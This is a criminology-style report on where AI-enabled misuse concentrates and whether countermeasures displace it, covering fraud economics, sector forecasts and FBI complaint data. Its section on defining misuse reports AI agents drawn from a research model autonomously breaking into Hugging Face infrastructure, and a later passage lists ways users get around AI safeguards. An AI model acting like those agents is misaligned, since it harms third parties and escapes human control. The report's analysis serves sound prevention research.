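# Where AI-enabled misuse concentrates, and whether countermeasures reduce it or move it elsewhere

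## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI-enabled misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to harm others. Fraudsters clone voices to get into bank accounts, hackers use chatbots to write malicious code, and some people turn ordinary photographs of classmates into sexual images. AI companies, banks and governments respond with countermeasures, which range from a chatbot's refusals to a delay on large payments. Whoever pays for a countermeasure usually counts the attacks it stops, which leaves out what the blocked attackers did next.

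In an invented example, a large bank loses £10 million a year to callers who imitate its customers with cloned voices. It adds a check that detects synthetic speech, and a year later its losses are down to £4 million. Over the same year, losses to this fraud at a smaller bank without the check rise from £1 million to £3 million. Did the check reduce harm?

If every extra pound lost at the smaller bank went to callers whom the large bank had turned away, the check prevented £6 million of losses at the large bank but moved £2 million to the smaller one, for a net reduction of £4 million. But voice cloning may have spread everywhere that year. In that case, the smaller bank might have lost the extra money anyway, and the large bank would have lost more than £10 million without its check, so the net reduction would be larger than £4 million. Alternatively, some of the callers may have given up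 on banks and turned to blackmail, which neither bank records, and the net reduction would then be smaller. Equal losses can also do unequal harm, since the smaller bank's customers might be poorer and take longer to recover.

The net effect of a countermeasure is the harm it prevents where it applies, minus the harm it displaces elsewhere, plus any drop in offending where it doesn't apply. Criminologists have studied this calculation since at least the 1970s, mostly for car locks, cameras and police patrols.

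### What counts as misuse

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, describes three categories of AI crime that Hayward and Maas proposed in 2021. In crimes with AI, a person uses AI as a tool. Crimes against AI exploit weaknesses in an AI system, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. In crimes by AI, the system carries out much of the crime autonomously. AI-enabled misuse corresponds to crimes with AI, except that the harm need not be illegal, since laws on fake sexual images, for example, differ between countries.

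Misuse, as this report uses the term, excludes accidents, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice to someone who asked in good faith. It also excludes systems that act against the people running them. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes an attack in July 2026 in which about 700 AI agents, drawn from an internal OpenAI research model, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was not misuse because no human directed it. It would have been misuse if a person had sent the agents, even if the agents had chosen every step themselves.

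The boundary has a practical purpose, because displacement, in the criminologists' sense, requires someone who wants something and looks for another way to get it. An accident involves no such person. An autonomous agent may well try another route when one is blocked, but whether evidence about burglars applies to it is a separate question.

### Routine activity theory

The American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory in 1979 to explain why crime in the United States had risen steeply since about 1960, even though incomes and schooling were rising too. If deprivation drove people to crime, crime should have fallen. They argued that prosperity had put more things worth stealing in places where nobody was watching them. More women had jobs outside the home and more people lived alone, so more houses stood empty in the daytime. Shops were also selling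 more goods, such as small televisions, that were valuable and light enough to carry off.

*Crime analysis for problem solvers in 60 small steps* (2016), a manual for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes the theory's three elements. A predatory crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target to meet at a time and place with no capable guardian. The target can be a person or a thing, and the guardian can be a person or a device. A guardian must be capable as well as present, so a bank clerk who takes a call but cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one is not a guardian in this sense.

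A crime needs all three elements, so crime can rise while the number of would-be criminals stays the same. Cohen and Felson therefore took the supply of offenders as given. The manual justifies this on the grounds that ordinary greed and selfishness explain most criminal motives well enough. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Felson kept the term "likely" offender and avoided "motivated" because the theory deliberately sets motivation aside.

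This choice matters for displacement. Older theories attribute crime to offenders' dispositions. Clarke and Weisburd point out in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that, on this view, a lock can move burglaries but not reduce their number. If the number of crimes also depends on targets and guardians, as the newer theory holds, a lock can lower the total. Clarke and Weisburd read the newer theory as predicting a fall with no threat of displacement. That seems too strong, because the theory doesn't cover what a blocked offender does next. To explain that, criminologists use a different idea, that offenders weigh the effort and risk of the alternatives against their rewards.

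AI also makes it harder to take the supply of offenders as given. A person who could never have written a convincing letter in a foreign language can now send thousands. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more able a person is to do harm with an AI system than without it. Where uplift is large, the number of people able to commit an offence may grow along with the number of targets.

### Handlers, managers and who they are when the tool is an AI model

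Later work added two more kinds of people who prevent crime: the handler, who supervises a likely offender, and the manager, who supervises a place. Felson, in *Those Who Discourage Crime*, credits the criminologist John Eck with the scheme, which combined Felson's earlier work on handlers with Eck's own idea of the manager. Elffers (2023), in *On preventive guardianship*, points out that this narrowed "guardian" to someone who supervises targets, whereas Cohen and Felson had originally used the word for anyone who discourages crime.

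When an AI model is the tool, guardians are the easiest to identify. They include the large bank's fraud team, its voice check, and a daughter who tells her father to hang up.

The company that runs an AI service is best seen as a place manager, because it decides what its model will do for users, can watch for abuse, and can close accounts. Victims are not present in a chatbot, but managers can matter even in places without victims. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's manual describes a scrap yard in the English village of Staining that took in stolen cars and other loot. Arrests did not solve the problem, but after the local constable closed the yard under pollution laws, crime in the village fell substantially. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) proposes defining a "cyberplace" by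 its location, state and function, and counts services and software as well as websites, so an AI service fits the definition.

The idea of a place manager fits less well with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A fraudster who runs such a model on his own computer is his own place manager. Other managers remain, such as the phone company that carries his calls, but nobody else supervises the model.

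Handlers are the hardest role to fill. In the original scheme, they are people who know the offender well, such as parents, teachers and friends, though probation officers sometimes take their place. A teenager who makes fake nude images of a classmate has such handlers, but a fraudster working from another continent may be close only to other fraudsters. An AI company sees a user's past requests and can send warnings, but this is at best a weak form of handling.

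### Situational crime prevention

Situational crime prevention is the practice of removing opportunities for crime, rather than reforming or imprisoning offenders. Its methods fall into five groups: those that raise the effort an offence takes, raise the risk, reduce the reward, reduce provocations or remove excuses. A voice-cloning company that demands a live recording of the speaker's consent raises the effort. A bank that holds large transfers for a day, so it can still recall the money, reduces the reward. A notice on an image generator stating that sexual images of real people are illegal removes an excuse.

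These measures work largely by influencing what offenders believe. A measure they don't know about can still stop an attempt, but it does little to deter them from trying.

Countermeasures also work on specific offences. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's manual lists eleven crimes that police file under "auto crime", from stealing hubcaps to carjacking, and an engine immobiliser prevents only some of them. "AI fraud" is a similarly broad category, so a check for cloned voices does nothing about a forged invoice.

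### Displacement

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009) defines displacement as crime moving from one place, time, target, offence or tactic to another because of a prevention effort. The table gives an invented AI example of each kind of displacement, alongside its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls outside what the countermeasure covered.

| What changes | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
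|---|---|---|
| Place | A user whose account one chatbot company closes opens an account with another company. | Misuse falls at the other company too, because users suspect that the two share names. |
| Time | Callers with cloned voices ring at weekends, when the bank's fraud team is off duty. | Weekend calls fall too, because callers do not know the team's hours. |
| Target | The callers try a smaller bank that has no voice check. | Calls to the smaller bank fall too, because callers cannot tell which banks have the check. |
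| Method | The callers drop the cloned voices and send AI-written emails that talk customers into paying. | The emails fall too, because fraudsters come to see this bank as a poor prospect. |
| Offence | A group gives up bank fraud and blackmails people with fake sexual images. | The group's blackmail falls along with its fraud, because its members decide that AI-aided crime no longer pays. |

Some lists add a sixth kind, offender displacement, in which new people take the place of those who have stopped. For example, the police arrest a man who sells a phishing tool built on a chatbot, and a rival picks up his customers. Guerette calls this replacement and uses "displacement" only for changes the same offenders make to carry on. The distinction helps with diagnosis, but the harm comes back either way, so an estimate of the net effect has to include it.

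Two old cases in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* show that a countermeasure can mostly move crime or mostly reduce it. In 1970, Britain made steering column locks compulsory in new cars. New cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft hardly changed because thieves took older cars instead. In 1980, Germany began enforcing helmet laws for motorcyclists, which made a thief without a helmet easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 that year to about 50,000 in 1986. Over the same period, car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts were lower in 1986 than in 1980. Even if all 6,000 extra car thefts were displaced motorcycle thefts, they would offset only about 6% of the drop in motorcycle thefts.

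An old car is a close substitute for a new one, while a bicycle is a poor substitute for a motorcycle. A bank without a voice check is roughly as close a substitute for a bank with one as an old car was for a new car in 1970, so there is reason to worry about the smaller bank in the example. But this doesn't justify assuming that displacement is the usual result. In the evaluations that Guerette reviews, researchers found displacement in 26% of the instances where they looked for it, and diffusion in 27%.

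Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the one it replaces, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when it does more. Some commentators believe that car immobilisers led to more carjackings, because thieves who could no longer start a parked car without its keys had to get them from the driver. If so, a count of stolen cars would leave out most of the harm.

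Adaptation is a slower process in which offenders as a whole, including newcomers, discover new weaknesses after a measure has been in place for some time. In the mid-1990s British card issuers, working with the police and the Home Office, cut losses from card fraud by having shops seek authorisation for smaller purchases and by delivering new cards more securely. Losses later rose again, mainly through counterfeit cards and through internet purchases, which don't require showing a card. Anyone evaluating the measures after only two years would have judged them a clear success.

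### Diffusion of benefits

Clarke and Weisburd introduced the term "diffusion of benefits" for an effect that evaluators had repeatedly come across under names like "halo effect" and "free bonus". They identified two ways it happens.

One is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far the new risk extends. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the children seem to have concluded that most buses had cameras. In a case from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, thefts and vandalism in a university's car parks fell from 138 to 65 in the year after a camera was installed, and fell just as much in the one car park outside the camera's view.

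The other is discouragement, where the offence seems to offenders like too much work for the reward. On one British housing estate, burglars had been targeting the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but burglary fell across the estate. Burglars could no longer count on finding a meter with money in it.

The closest parallel to a bank's check for voice fraud is Caller-ID, which shows the number of an incoming call. After it arrived in parts of New Jersey, annoying calls fell by about 20%, although only 1 to 2% of customers had the device. Callers had no way of knowing who did. A bank's check might likewise reduce fraud both at that bank and at banks without one, but this depends on fraudsters not knowing which banks have it. A fraudster who can have an AI system ring every bank in the country may find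 out within a day.

### Safeguards and protections

Safeguards are countermeasures applied at the AI system, such as refusals, classifiers that screen requests, account bans, and limits on who gets access. Protections are countermeasures applied on the possible victim's side, such as the large bank's voice check or a payment delay. In the terms of routine activity theory, safeguards come mostly from place managers and protections from guardians.

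Safeguards on AI models and protections for potential victims displace offending in different ways. If a voice-cloning service turns a fraudster away, he can still pursue the same victim by rewording the request, signing up with a competitor, downloading an open-weight model, or imitating the voice himself. If a voice check at the bank stops him instead, he can use the same tool on another victim or look for another way into the same bank. An evaluator looking for displacement should therefore check other AI models first after a safeguard is introduced, and other victims first after a protection is. Looking in the wrong place tends to make a countermeasure seem more effective than it is.

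Safeguards and protections also differ in coverage. A system's safeguards shield every possible victim, but only from that system's users, while a protection shields one victim from every tool it can detect, including tools with no safeguards.

A few countermeasures work only if both the AI provider and the organization being targeted take part. For example, a voice-cloning company might add an inaudible mark to all the speech it generates, and banks might check calls for that mark. A caller with a cloned voice can still get through by using a model that leaves no mark or by calling a bank that doesn't check for one, so an evaluator has to look for both.

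## How to predict which targets AI makes more attractive

A bank or a school cannot use routine activity theory alone to decide what to protect first, because almost anything of value lacks a capable guardian at some moment. An analyst can rank the possible targets by scoring each for its value to an offender, how easily an offender can reach it, and how well it is guarded. The analyst then scores them again, assuming the offender has a current AI system, and looks for scores that changed. A bank helpline that recognises customers by their voices would score higher the second time, because it was a poor target until voice cloning became cheap. The score for cash would change little, since cash has always attracted thieves and a chatbot does little to alter that.

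### What makes a target suitable

Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, sum up a target's suitability with the acronym VIVA: value, inertia, visibility and access. They judge all four from the offender's point of view. For example, record shops lose more copies of a current hit to theft than of a Beethoven CD at about the same price, because most thieves would rather have the hit. Inertia is the target's weight, and Felson and Clarke report that the weight of the smallest television sold each year was the best predictor of annual burglary rates. Visibility is exposure to offenders, as when valuables are left by a window, and access covers anything that makes the target easy to get to.

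Clarke (1999) proposed a longer checklist for stolen goods, CRAVED, which says thieves prefer things that are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (easy to sell). He suggests that ease of sale alone may determine how much of a product they take. Preferences also depend on the kind of theft. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Know the products that are CRAVED by thieves* describes research from the 1980s in which joyriders chose cars with powerful acceleration, while thieves who wanted the contents broke into Volkswagens, whose good radios fitted many other models. Each target therefore needs a separate score for each type of offence. This also applies online. *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization* (Huber, Pospisil and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people in Austria, found that victims of financial, data and personal cybercrimes differed in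 how well guarded they were.

Parts of the checklist don't help rank targets online. Newman and Clarke, who apply CRAVED to computer crime, point out that data and software are easy to conceal, remove and find. But that is true of nearly all data, so it doesn't distinguish one database from another. Ease of disposal is still useful, because a thief with a million passwords has to turn them into money he can keep, which requires bank accounts and people willing to move the money.

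The best direct test of these scores online gives them mixed support. In *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) studied six cybercrimes in a sample of 9,161 people. Visibility clearly affected who became a victim. Accessibility and people's own guardianship mattered for some of the crimes, while value and technical protection had almost no effect. One plausible reason value mattered so little is that most online attacks at the time were sent indiscriminately, by attackers who could not see how much each person owned.

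The table adapts the two checklists to four kinds of target.

| Target | Value to the offender | Accessibility | Guardianship | What AI changes most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The money in it, or the other accounts it opens | How the owner proves identity, and how much of that proof is public | Login checks, alerts, a fraud team | Accessibility, where a voice, face or writing style counts as proof |
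| Payment | The amount, less whatever the bank claws back | Who can approve it, and how a stranger can contact them | A second approver, a delay, a call back to a known number | The labour of posing as a boss, supplier or relative |
| Reputation | Hush money, revenge, status or sexual gratification | Public photographs and recordings, and a route to an audience | Friends, parents, schools, the sites that carry the material | The compromising material no longer has to exist |
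| Computer system | Ransom, saleable data, use of the machine | Unrepaired flaws that an outsider can reach | Security staff, updates, backups | The labour of finding flaws and reading stolen files |

A scale from 0 to 3 is precise enough. For example, accounts at a bank that identifies callers by voice score 3 for value. Their accessibility was 1 when a fraudster had to imitate the customer's voice unaided, and voice cloning raises it to 3. If an account opens only with a physical security key, its accessibility stays at 1 with or without AI. A convincing caller may still persuade the customer to send the money, but that is a different offence and needs its own row. The scores should not be added together, because a target that is safe because no offender wants it could still get a high total if it is easy to access.

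Guardianship is the easiest score to get wrong, because people count security devices instead of judging how well they work. Tilley, Farrell and Clarke (2015), in *Target Suitability and the Crime Drop*, note that door and window locks were already common in England and Wales before burglary began to fall around 1993. Between 1994 and 2003, burglaries in which the burglar had to overcome some security fell by 59%, while those by other means, such as an unlocked door, fell by 28%. They infer that locks had improved in quality more than they had spread. An analyst who gives a firm full marks because its staff log in with a code sent by text message is making the same mistake. The score should depend on whether that code would stop a caller who sounds like the IT department and asks for it.

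### The break-even rule

When an offender wants money, rough figures can replace scores. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a success brings in *V*. The expected profit is *pV* − *c*, so a target is worth attacking only if *V* is greater than *c*/*p*.

In a hypothetical fraud, a gang spends $2 on wages and phone bills for each person it contacts, and one in 500 sends money. Reaching 500 people costs $1,000, so targeting people who could lose less than that is unprofitable. If an AI system does the work for $0.10 a contact, reaching 500 people costs only $50, and the threshold falls to that amount.

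Herley (2012) derives the same condition in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, but states it as a minimum share of people who would yield money. Attacking everyone is profitable if that share exceeds *C*/(*G* + *C*), where *C* is the cost of an attack and *G* is the gain from a successful one after costs. If the share is 1%, *G* must exceed 99 times *C*, which means the gross takings must exceed 100 times the cost, as in the simpler formula.

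The success rate matters as much as the cost:

| Cost per contact | 0.02% succeed | 0.2% succeed | 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| $0.50 | $2,500 | $250 | $50 |
| $0.10 | $500 | $50 | $10 |

AI could push the success rate either way. A message that mentions the victim's employer and last holiday should work more often than a generic one. But if cloned-voice calls become common, people stop trusting calls and fewer attacks succeed. A twentyfold fall in the success rate, to 0.01%, would cancel the whole saving and put the threshold back at $1,000. Forecasts based only on how much AI lowers the cost of an attack omit these changes in the success rate.

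The simple rule also hides several costs, and the effect of AI depends on which of them it reduces. One is the labour of corresponding with people who reply, which Herley notes is considerable for "Nigerian" emails. Suppose that 500 people are contacted at $0.10 each, ten reply, one of those pays, and each reply takes up $20 of a scammer's time. The threshold is then $250 rather than $50, because correspondence adds $200. An AI system that can hold each conversation for $1 brings the threshold down to $60. Herley also uses the cost of correspondence to explain why scammers tell far-fetched stories. Such stories repel everybody except the most gullible, so scammers waste less time on people who will never pay. If conversation costs almost nothing, that reason disappears, and scam stories should become more plausible.

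The risk of punishment also adds to an offender's costs. Suppose each contact carries a one in 100,000 chance of a prison term that the offender would pay $50,000 to avoid, which adds $0.50 to the cost of every contact. The threshold rises from $1,000 to $1,250 for the gang paying $2 per contact, but sixfold, from $50 to $300, for the gang paying $0.10. Once labour is cheap, the risk an offender perceives makes up most of the cost, so changing that risk has a proportionally larger effect on the threshold.

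*V* has to be what the offender keeps. Herley counts an attack as a failure if it captures someone's banking password but the attacker cannot move the money irreversibly. If a bank recovers 80% of what fraudsters take, their threshold becomes five times as high, even if the bank blocks none of their calls.

Attacks on software have a large upfront cost. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) model the value of such an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. They observe that a flaw in a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. As a hypothetical example, an exploit that costs $200,000 to develop and earns $2 per user needs 100,000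 users to break even. If it cost $4,000 to develop, it would need 2,000. When the paper was written in May 2025, AI models were worse than experts at finding flaws, and some of the attacks the researchers tested cost too much to use widely. Models have since become far better at finding them.

They also measured a break-even point on real data. They used language models to search half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, for passwords and other secrets. A model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its hits were correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. The tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. If removing false hits costs the thief nothing, the model is more profitable than the tool once a password is worth more than $0.40.

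A target above the threshold is profitable to attack, but attackers may still pass it over. In Herley's model, they get the best return from the victims who are easiest to identify, and leave many others alone. He shows that if the share of people who would yield money falls tenfold, the number of victims found can fall a thousandfold, even if the attacker remains just as good at identifying them. When such people are rarer, more attempts fail, so the attacker has to target only the likeliest victims. This is encouraging for protections that reach only part of a population, but less so if AI makes attackers better at telling people apart, as the Enron experiment suggests.

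### Predictions that can fail

More people use AI every year, so AI-enabled misuse could grow everywhere even if the theory is wrong. A fair test compares how fast different kinds of offence grow. Some of these comparisons can use complaints to the FBI or the criminal forum posts that Cambridge researchers have studied.

AI should cause the fastest growth in offences that were limited by labour. Romance fraud takes weeks of conversation, so AI can save a fraudster much more than it saves a bulk spammer, whose costs Herley already treats as roughly zero. If spam and romance fraud grow at the same pace, cheaper labour is probably not the cause. In an older example, American phone companies wrote off nearly $450 million in the first half of 1996 because criminals had cloned their customers' mobile phones. New technology had nearly ended cloning by December 1999, yet fraud using accounts opened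 under false names did not soar. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests that organised criminals could mass-produce cloned phones but not false accounts. AI can now write the applications and generate the documents, so offences of this kind should be among the fastest growing.

The size of losses gives a sharper test. If the threshold for a profitable crime falls from $1,000 to $50, crimes worth between $50 and $1,000 become profitable, so the typical loss should shrink as the number of victims grows. If large losses grow and small ones do not, AI is mostly helping offenders persuade rich victims, or some other cost, such as laundering, still sets the threshold.

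Fraud should also rise faster at organisations that accept a voice, a face or a familiar writing style as proof of identity than at similar ones that check a device or call back on a known number. It should rise faster where payment is final, as with cryptocurrency and many instant transfers, than where a bank can reverse it, and faster where there are few guardians. Low thresholds may reduce the number of guardians, because people have less reason to report, investigate or prosecute a small loss. *The internet and its opportunities for cybercrime* (Koops, 2010) lists the aggregation of many small gains among the internet's risk factors for this reason.

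The riskiest prediction is that wealth should begin to affect who becomes a victim and how much an attacker demands, even among people who show no outward sign of it. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort however many people they reach from attacks that take effort per victim, which are profitable only if a few victims are visibly much richer than the rest. The prediction follows if, as Carlini and colleagues expect, AI lets attackers reach many people while tailoring the attack to each one. In 2016, Leukfeldt and Yar found that wealth had almost no effect on whether people became victims. If a repeat of their survey gives the same result, attackers are not yet tailoring at scale.

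### Six sectors

Banks hold the most money and employ the most people to protect it. AI mainly changes how easily criminals can get into accounts, because it can imitate the voice or face that a helpline or video check accepts as proof of identity. When a bank closes that route, criminals can reach the customer more easily than the account, and a caller posing as the bank's fraud team can persuade her to send the money herself. Losses should therefore build up more in payments that customers approve, especially instant ones, than in break-ins to the bank's systems.

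AI makes stolen patient records more valuable to thieves. Hospitals attract extortion because they cannot stop work and because patients want their records kept private. A gang that stole a million files could not read them all, but a language model can pick out the patients with the most to hide. Threats to individual patients should therefore grow faster than demands on hospitals. Health insurers face a separate crime, false claims backed by invented medical notes, and AI speeds up writing the notes, which used to be the slow part.

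Thieves can reach less money in schools, and the score that changes most there is the one for reputations. Class photographs are easy to find, the offender often knows the victim, and no adult is present when a pupil makes a fake image at home. But the offender has parents and teachers close by, so warnings and supervision have a better chance of working here than against most AI-enabled misuse.

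Small firms should see the largest proportional rise in financially motivated attacks. A firm that could lose only $5,000 was rarely worth an afternoon's research. Such firms often have one bookkeeper who both receives and pays invoices, and may have nobody in charge of security. *Artificial intelligence in social engineering* (Dzuba, 2025), a literature review, argues that automated target selection makes even small frauds more profitable. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) makes a similar argument about extortion. Its research prototype uses a language model to write and run an attack for about $0.70, when average ransoms exceeded $2 million and gangs preferred prominent victims. Both arguments are about incentives rather than recorded crimes, and the $0.70 excludes the cost of collecting and laundering a ransom. Forged invoices should reach small firms in bulk before AI-run ransomware does, because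 they don't require breaking into a firm's systems.

Public benefits have an unusual gap in guardianship, because a person whose name is used to claim unemployment pay has no reason to check on a claim she never made. Agencies are also under pressure to pay quickly, and many accept scanned documents and a photograph of the claimant's face. Fraud should grow in benefit programs that work this way, and much less in those that match claims to payroll records or require claimants to appear in person. The supply of stolen personal details, which offenders still have to buy, may limit this growth.

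The dollar version of the rule is a poor predictor of which private people are targeted with sexual images, except in blackmail, because the classmate or former partner who makes such an image usually wants something other than money. The effort required still matters. When a convincing fake took hours of skilled editing, it made more sense to fake celebrities, whom thousands of strangers would want to see. An image that takes a minute is worth making even for one viewer. Victims should therefore increasingly be people the offender knows, and having ordinary photographs online, rather than being wealthy, should predict victimisation.

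### Objections

Majid Yar, in a 2005 essay reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), doubts that routine activity theory applies online unchanged. The theory explains crime by offenders and targets being in the same place at the same time, but the internet puts everyone within instant reach of everyone else. Although Yar accepts that the theory's core concepts largely carry over, Koops quotes him as saying that it "appears of limited utility" in this setting.

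One reply to Yar is to adopt the wider idea of place that Ife and colleagues propose. A caller and a bank clerk can then be said to meet on a helpline, which has opening hours, rules and a manager. The scoring procedure also doesn't depend on physical convergence, since it only needs some targets to be easier to reach than others, as they are. Yar's point still limits the procedure, because a burglar's home address helps police guess which streets he will try, while nothing comparable narrows down the victims of an online fraudster, particularly now that AI has removed most language barriers.

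The evidence is inconclusive. Williams (2016) modelled online identity theft across 27 European countries, using people's routines, personal guardianship and national guardianship (cyber security strategies) as predictors. Researchers can therefore measure these concepts online. But *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory’s Applicability in Cybercrimes* describes several studies in which online activity or a victim's finances failed to predict victimisation. Most of this research predates AI-tailored attacks, and it gives no reason to trust the scores without testing them.

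A more basic complaint is that the theory cannot be falsified. If a crime happened, the target must have been suitable and the guardian incapable. Steinmetz (2025), in *Routine Activities Theory?*, calls these elements potentially tautological. He argues that defining them by what offenders perceive does not solve the problem, because the theory then becomes indistinguishable from rational choice or deterrence theory. He still considers it extraordinarily useful for describing crime, and recommends treating it as an "approach", its original label. Felson (2025), in *Twelve Tests for Tautology, Applied to the Routine Activity Approach*, re-examined the 1979 paper and concluded that it passes all twelve, including tests of timing, exceptions and experiment.

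Even if Felson is right about the 1979 paper, an analyst in 2026 can decide which targets were "suitable" after seeing who lost money. The remedy is to define each score by something observable and write it down before looking at the losses. *Cybersecurity Expert Perspectives on Data Thieves’ Actions in Digital Environments* takes a step towards this by using expert interviews to turn the theory's terms into concrete measures for data theft from organisations. The burglary study by Tilley and colleagues is an example of a real test because its prediction could have failed, as forced entries might easily have fallen no faster than entries through unlocked doors. Steinmetz's other point stands. The break-even rule is rational choice theory, so if its predictions come true, only part of the credit belongs to routine activity theory.

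The last objection is that the theory ignores motive. This matters little for theft and fraud, because plenty of people want money, but it matters more where the motive is unusual or where AI changes who offends. Scoring a target's value from the offender's side helps only if the analyst knows what the offender wants. A revenge attack on a poor man, for example, looks senseless to an analyst who doesn't know about the grudge. The scores also don't account for growth in the number of offenders. If an image generator tempts teenagers who would never have learned photo editing, victims could multiply while every score stayed the same.

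### An earlier forecast

Experts attempted a similar ranking before today's AI systems existed. In February 2019, 31 people from universities, companies, police and government met at University College London to rate possible AI crimes. They scored each crime for harm, criminal profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat, and the organisers published the results in 2020. Audio and video impersonation came top. The other five in the highest group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

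The forecast has done well on deception. Impersonation and tailored phishing are now common in fraud, and the participants expected impersonation for gain to work best against individuals, not institutions. They considered large-scale blackmail hard to achieve because it required so much data and so many techniques together. But by 2025, Carlini and colleagues could have a single model search a company's emails and find, without human help, an executive's affair with another employee. The group ranked AI-driven hacking in the middle of the list and was unsure whether it was achievable. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that it was. As far as is publicly known, terrorists have not used driverless vehicles as weapons.

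The ranking's clearest error was in crimes against individuals. It had no separate category for fake sexual images of private people, and it put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group because each offence has a single victim and can't be scaled up. But an offence can also become common when many people each commit it once.

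## What records of AI-enabled misuse show

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI-enabled misuse, so a test of the predictions has to rely on victims' complaints, criminals' conversations and the accounts that AI companies close, all of which are incomplete. For example, a victim can report a fraud without knowing it involved AI, and an AI company can read a fraudster's requests but rarely learns who paid or how much.

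### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is a website where people report online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first with a section on AI. Of the 1,008,597 complaints received in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) had a link to AI, but they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

The table compares AI-linked losses with all losses for nine offences. The averages are losses per complaint. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier, often from a hijacked email account, and gets a firm to wire money.

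| Offence | AI-linked losses | All losses | AI share of losses | AI-linked complaints | Average loss, AI-linked | Average loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0m | $8,648.6m | 7.3% | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | $30.3m | $3,046.6m | 1.0% | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech support fraud | $19.5m | $2,134.7m | 0.9% | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
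| Romance and similar fraud | $19.0m | $929.3m | 2.0% | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Employment fraud | $12.6m | $362.9m | 3.5% | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Government impersonation | $7.1m | $797.9m | 0.9% | 260 | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Extortion | $2.9m | $122.5m | 2.4% | 1,764 | $1,700 | $1,400 |
| Harassment and stalking | $1.4m | $27.7m | 5.2% | 763 | $1,900 | $1,300 |
| Ransomware | $0 | $32.3m | 0% | 16 | $0 | $9,000 |

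Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-linked losses, compared with 41% of all losses. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that it was also the costliest category in the Federal Trade Commission's separate figures for 2025, at $7.9 billion.

Investment fraud's lead fits the theory because these frauds depend on long conversations, which AI makes cheaper, and because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, which a bank cannot recover. About 83% of AI-linked losses involved cryptocurrency, compared with 54% of all losses. But 84% of investment losses involved cryptocurrency whether or not the victim mentioned AI, so much of the difference comes from investment fraud's large share of AI-linked losses.

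The average loss in AI-linked investment complaints is 22% higher than in investment complaints as a whole. For business email compromise, the average AI-linked loss is 82% higher than the overall average. These figures seem to be evidence against the prediction that AI would make the typical loss smaller.

However, an average is a poor guide to the typical loss. If 99 people lose $200 each and one loses $5 million, the average is about $50,000. The FBI publishes no medians, and its AI figure for business email compromise is based on only 135 complaints, so a single $10 million loss would account for a third of it. People who lose $60 also have little reason to report it to the FBI. In romance and tech support fraud, the AI-linked averages are about 24% below the averages for all complaints, which is the direction the theory predicts. Still, the averages show that some AI-enabled fraud takes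 large sums.

### What it takes for a complaint to count

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, so these percentages don't measure how often AI is used. The victim usually has to notice the AI and mention it, and a good voice clone goes unnoticed. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most of these fraudsters used no AI.

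The label can also include fraud committed without AI. Someone who put her savings into a fake "AI trading program" would mention AI in her complaint even if the fraudsters had typed every message themselves. This could inflate the figure for investment fraud in particular, because AI is a fashionable investment. A fraudster posing as a firm's chief executive has no reason to mention AI. Some of the difference between 7% for investment fraud and 1% for business email compromise may therefore come from complaints in which AI was only part of the sales pitch.

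AI comes up in 2.7% of complaints from people under 18 and 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or over, though the older group bore $352 million of the AI-linked losses. Offenders may use AI more often against young people, or young people may be better at recognising it.

The rows of the FBI's AI tables add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and about $95 million of the headline totals without an offence. The FBI does not explain the gap. The tables omit 40% of AI-linked complaints, compared with about 24% of complaints in the tables for all crimes. The missing AI-linked complaints average about $10,700, compared with $59,200 for those in the tables, so the breakdown by offence leaves out many of the smaller cases. The AI share of any one offence could be higher than the table suggests.

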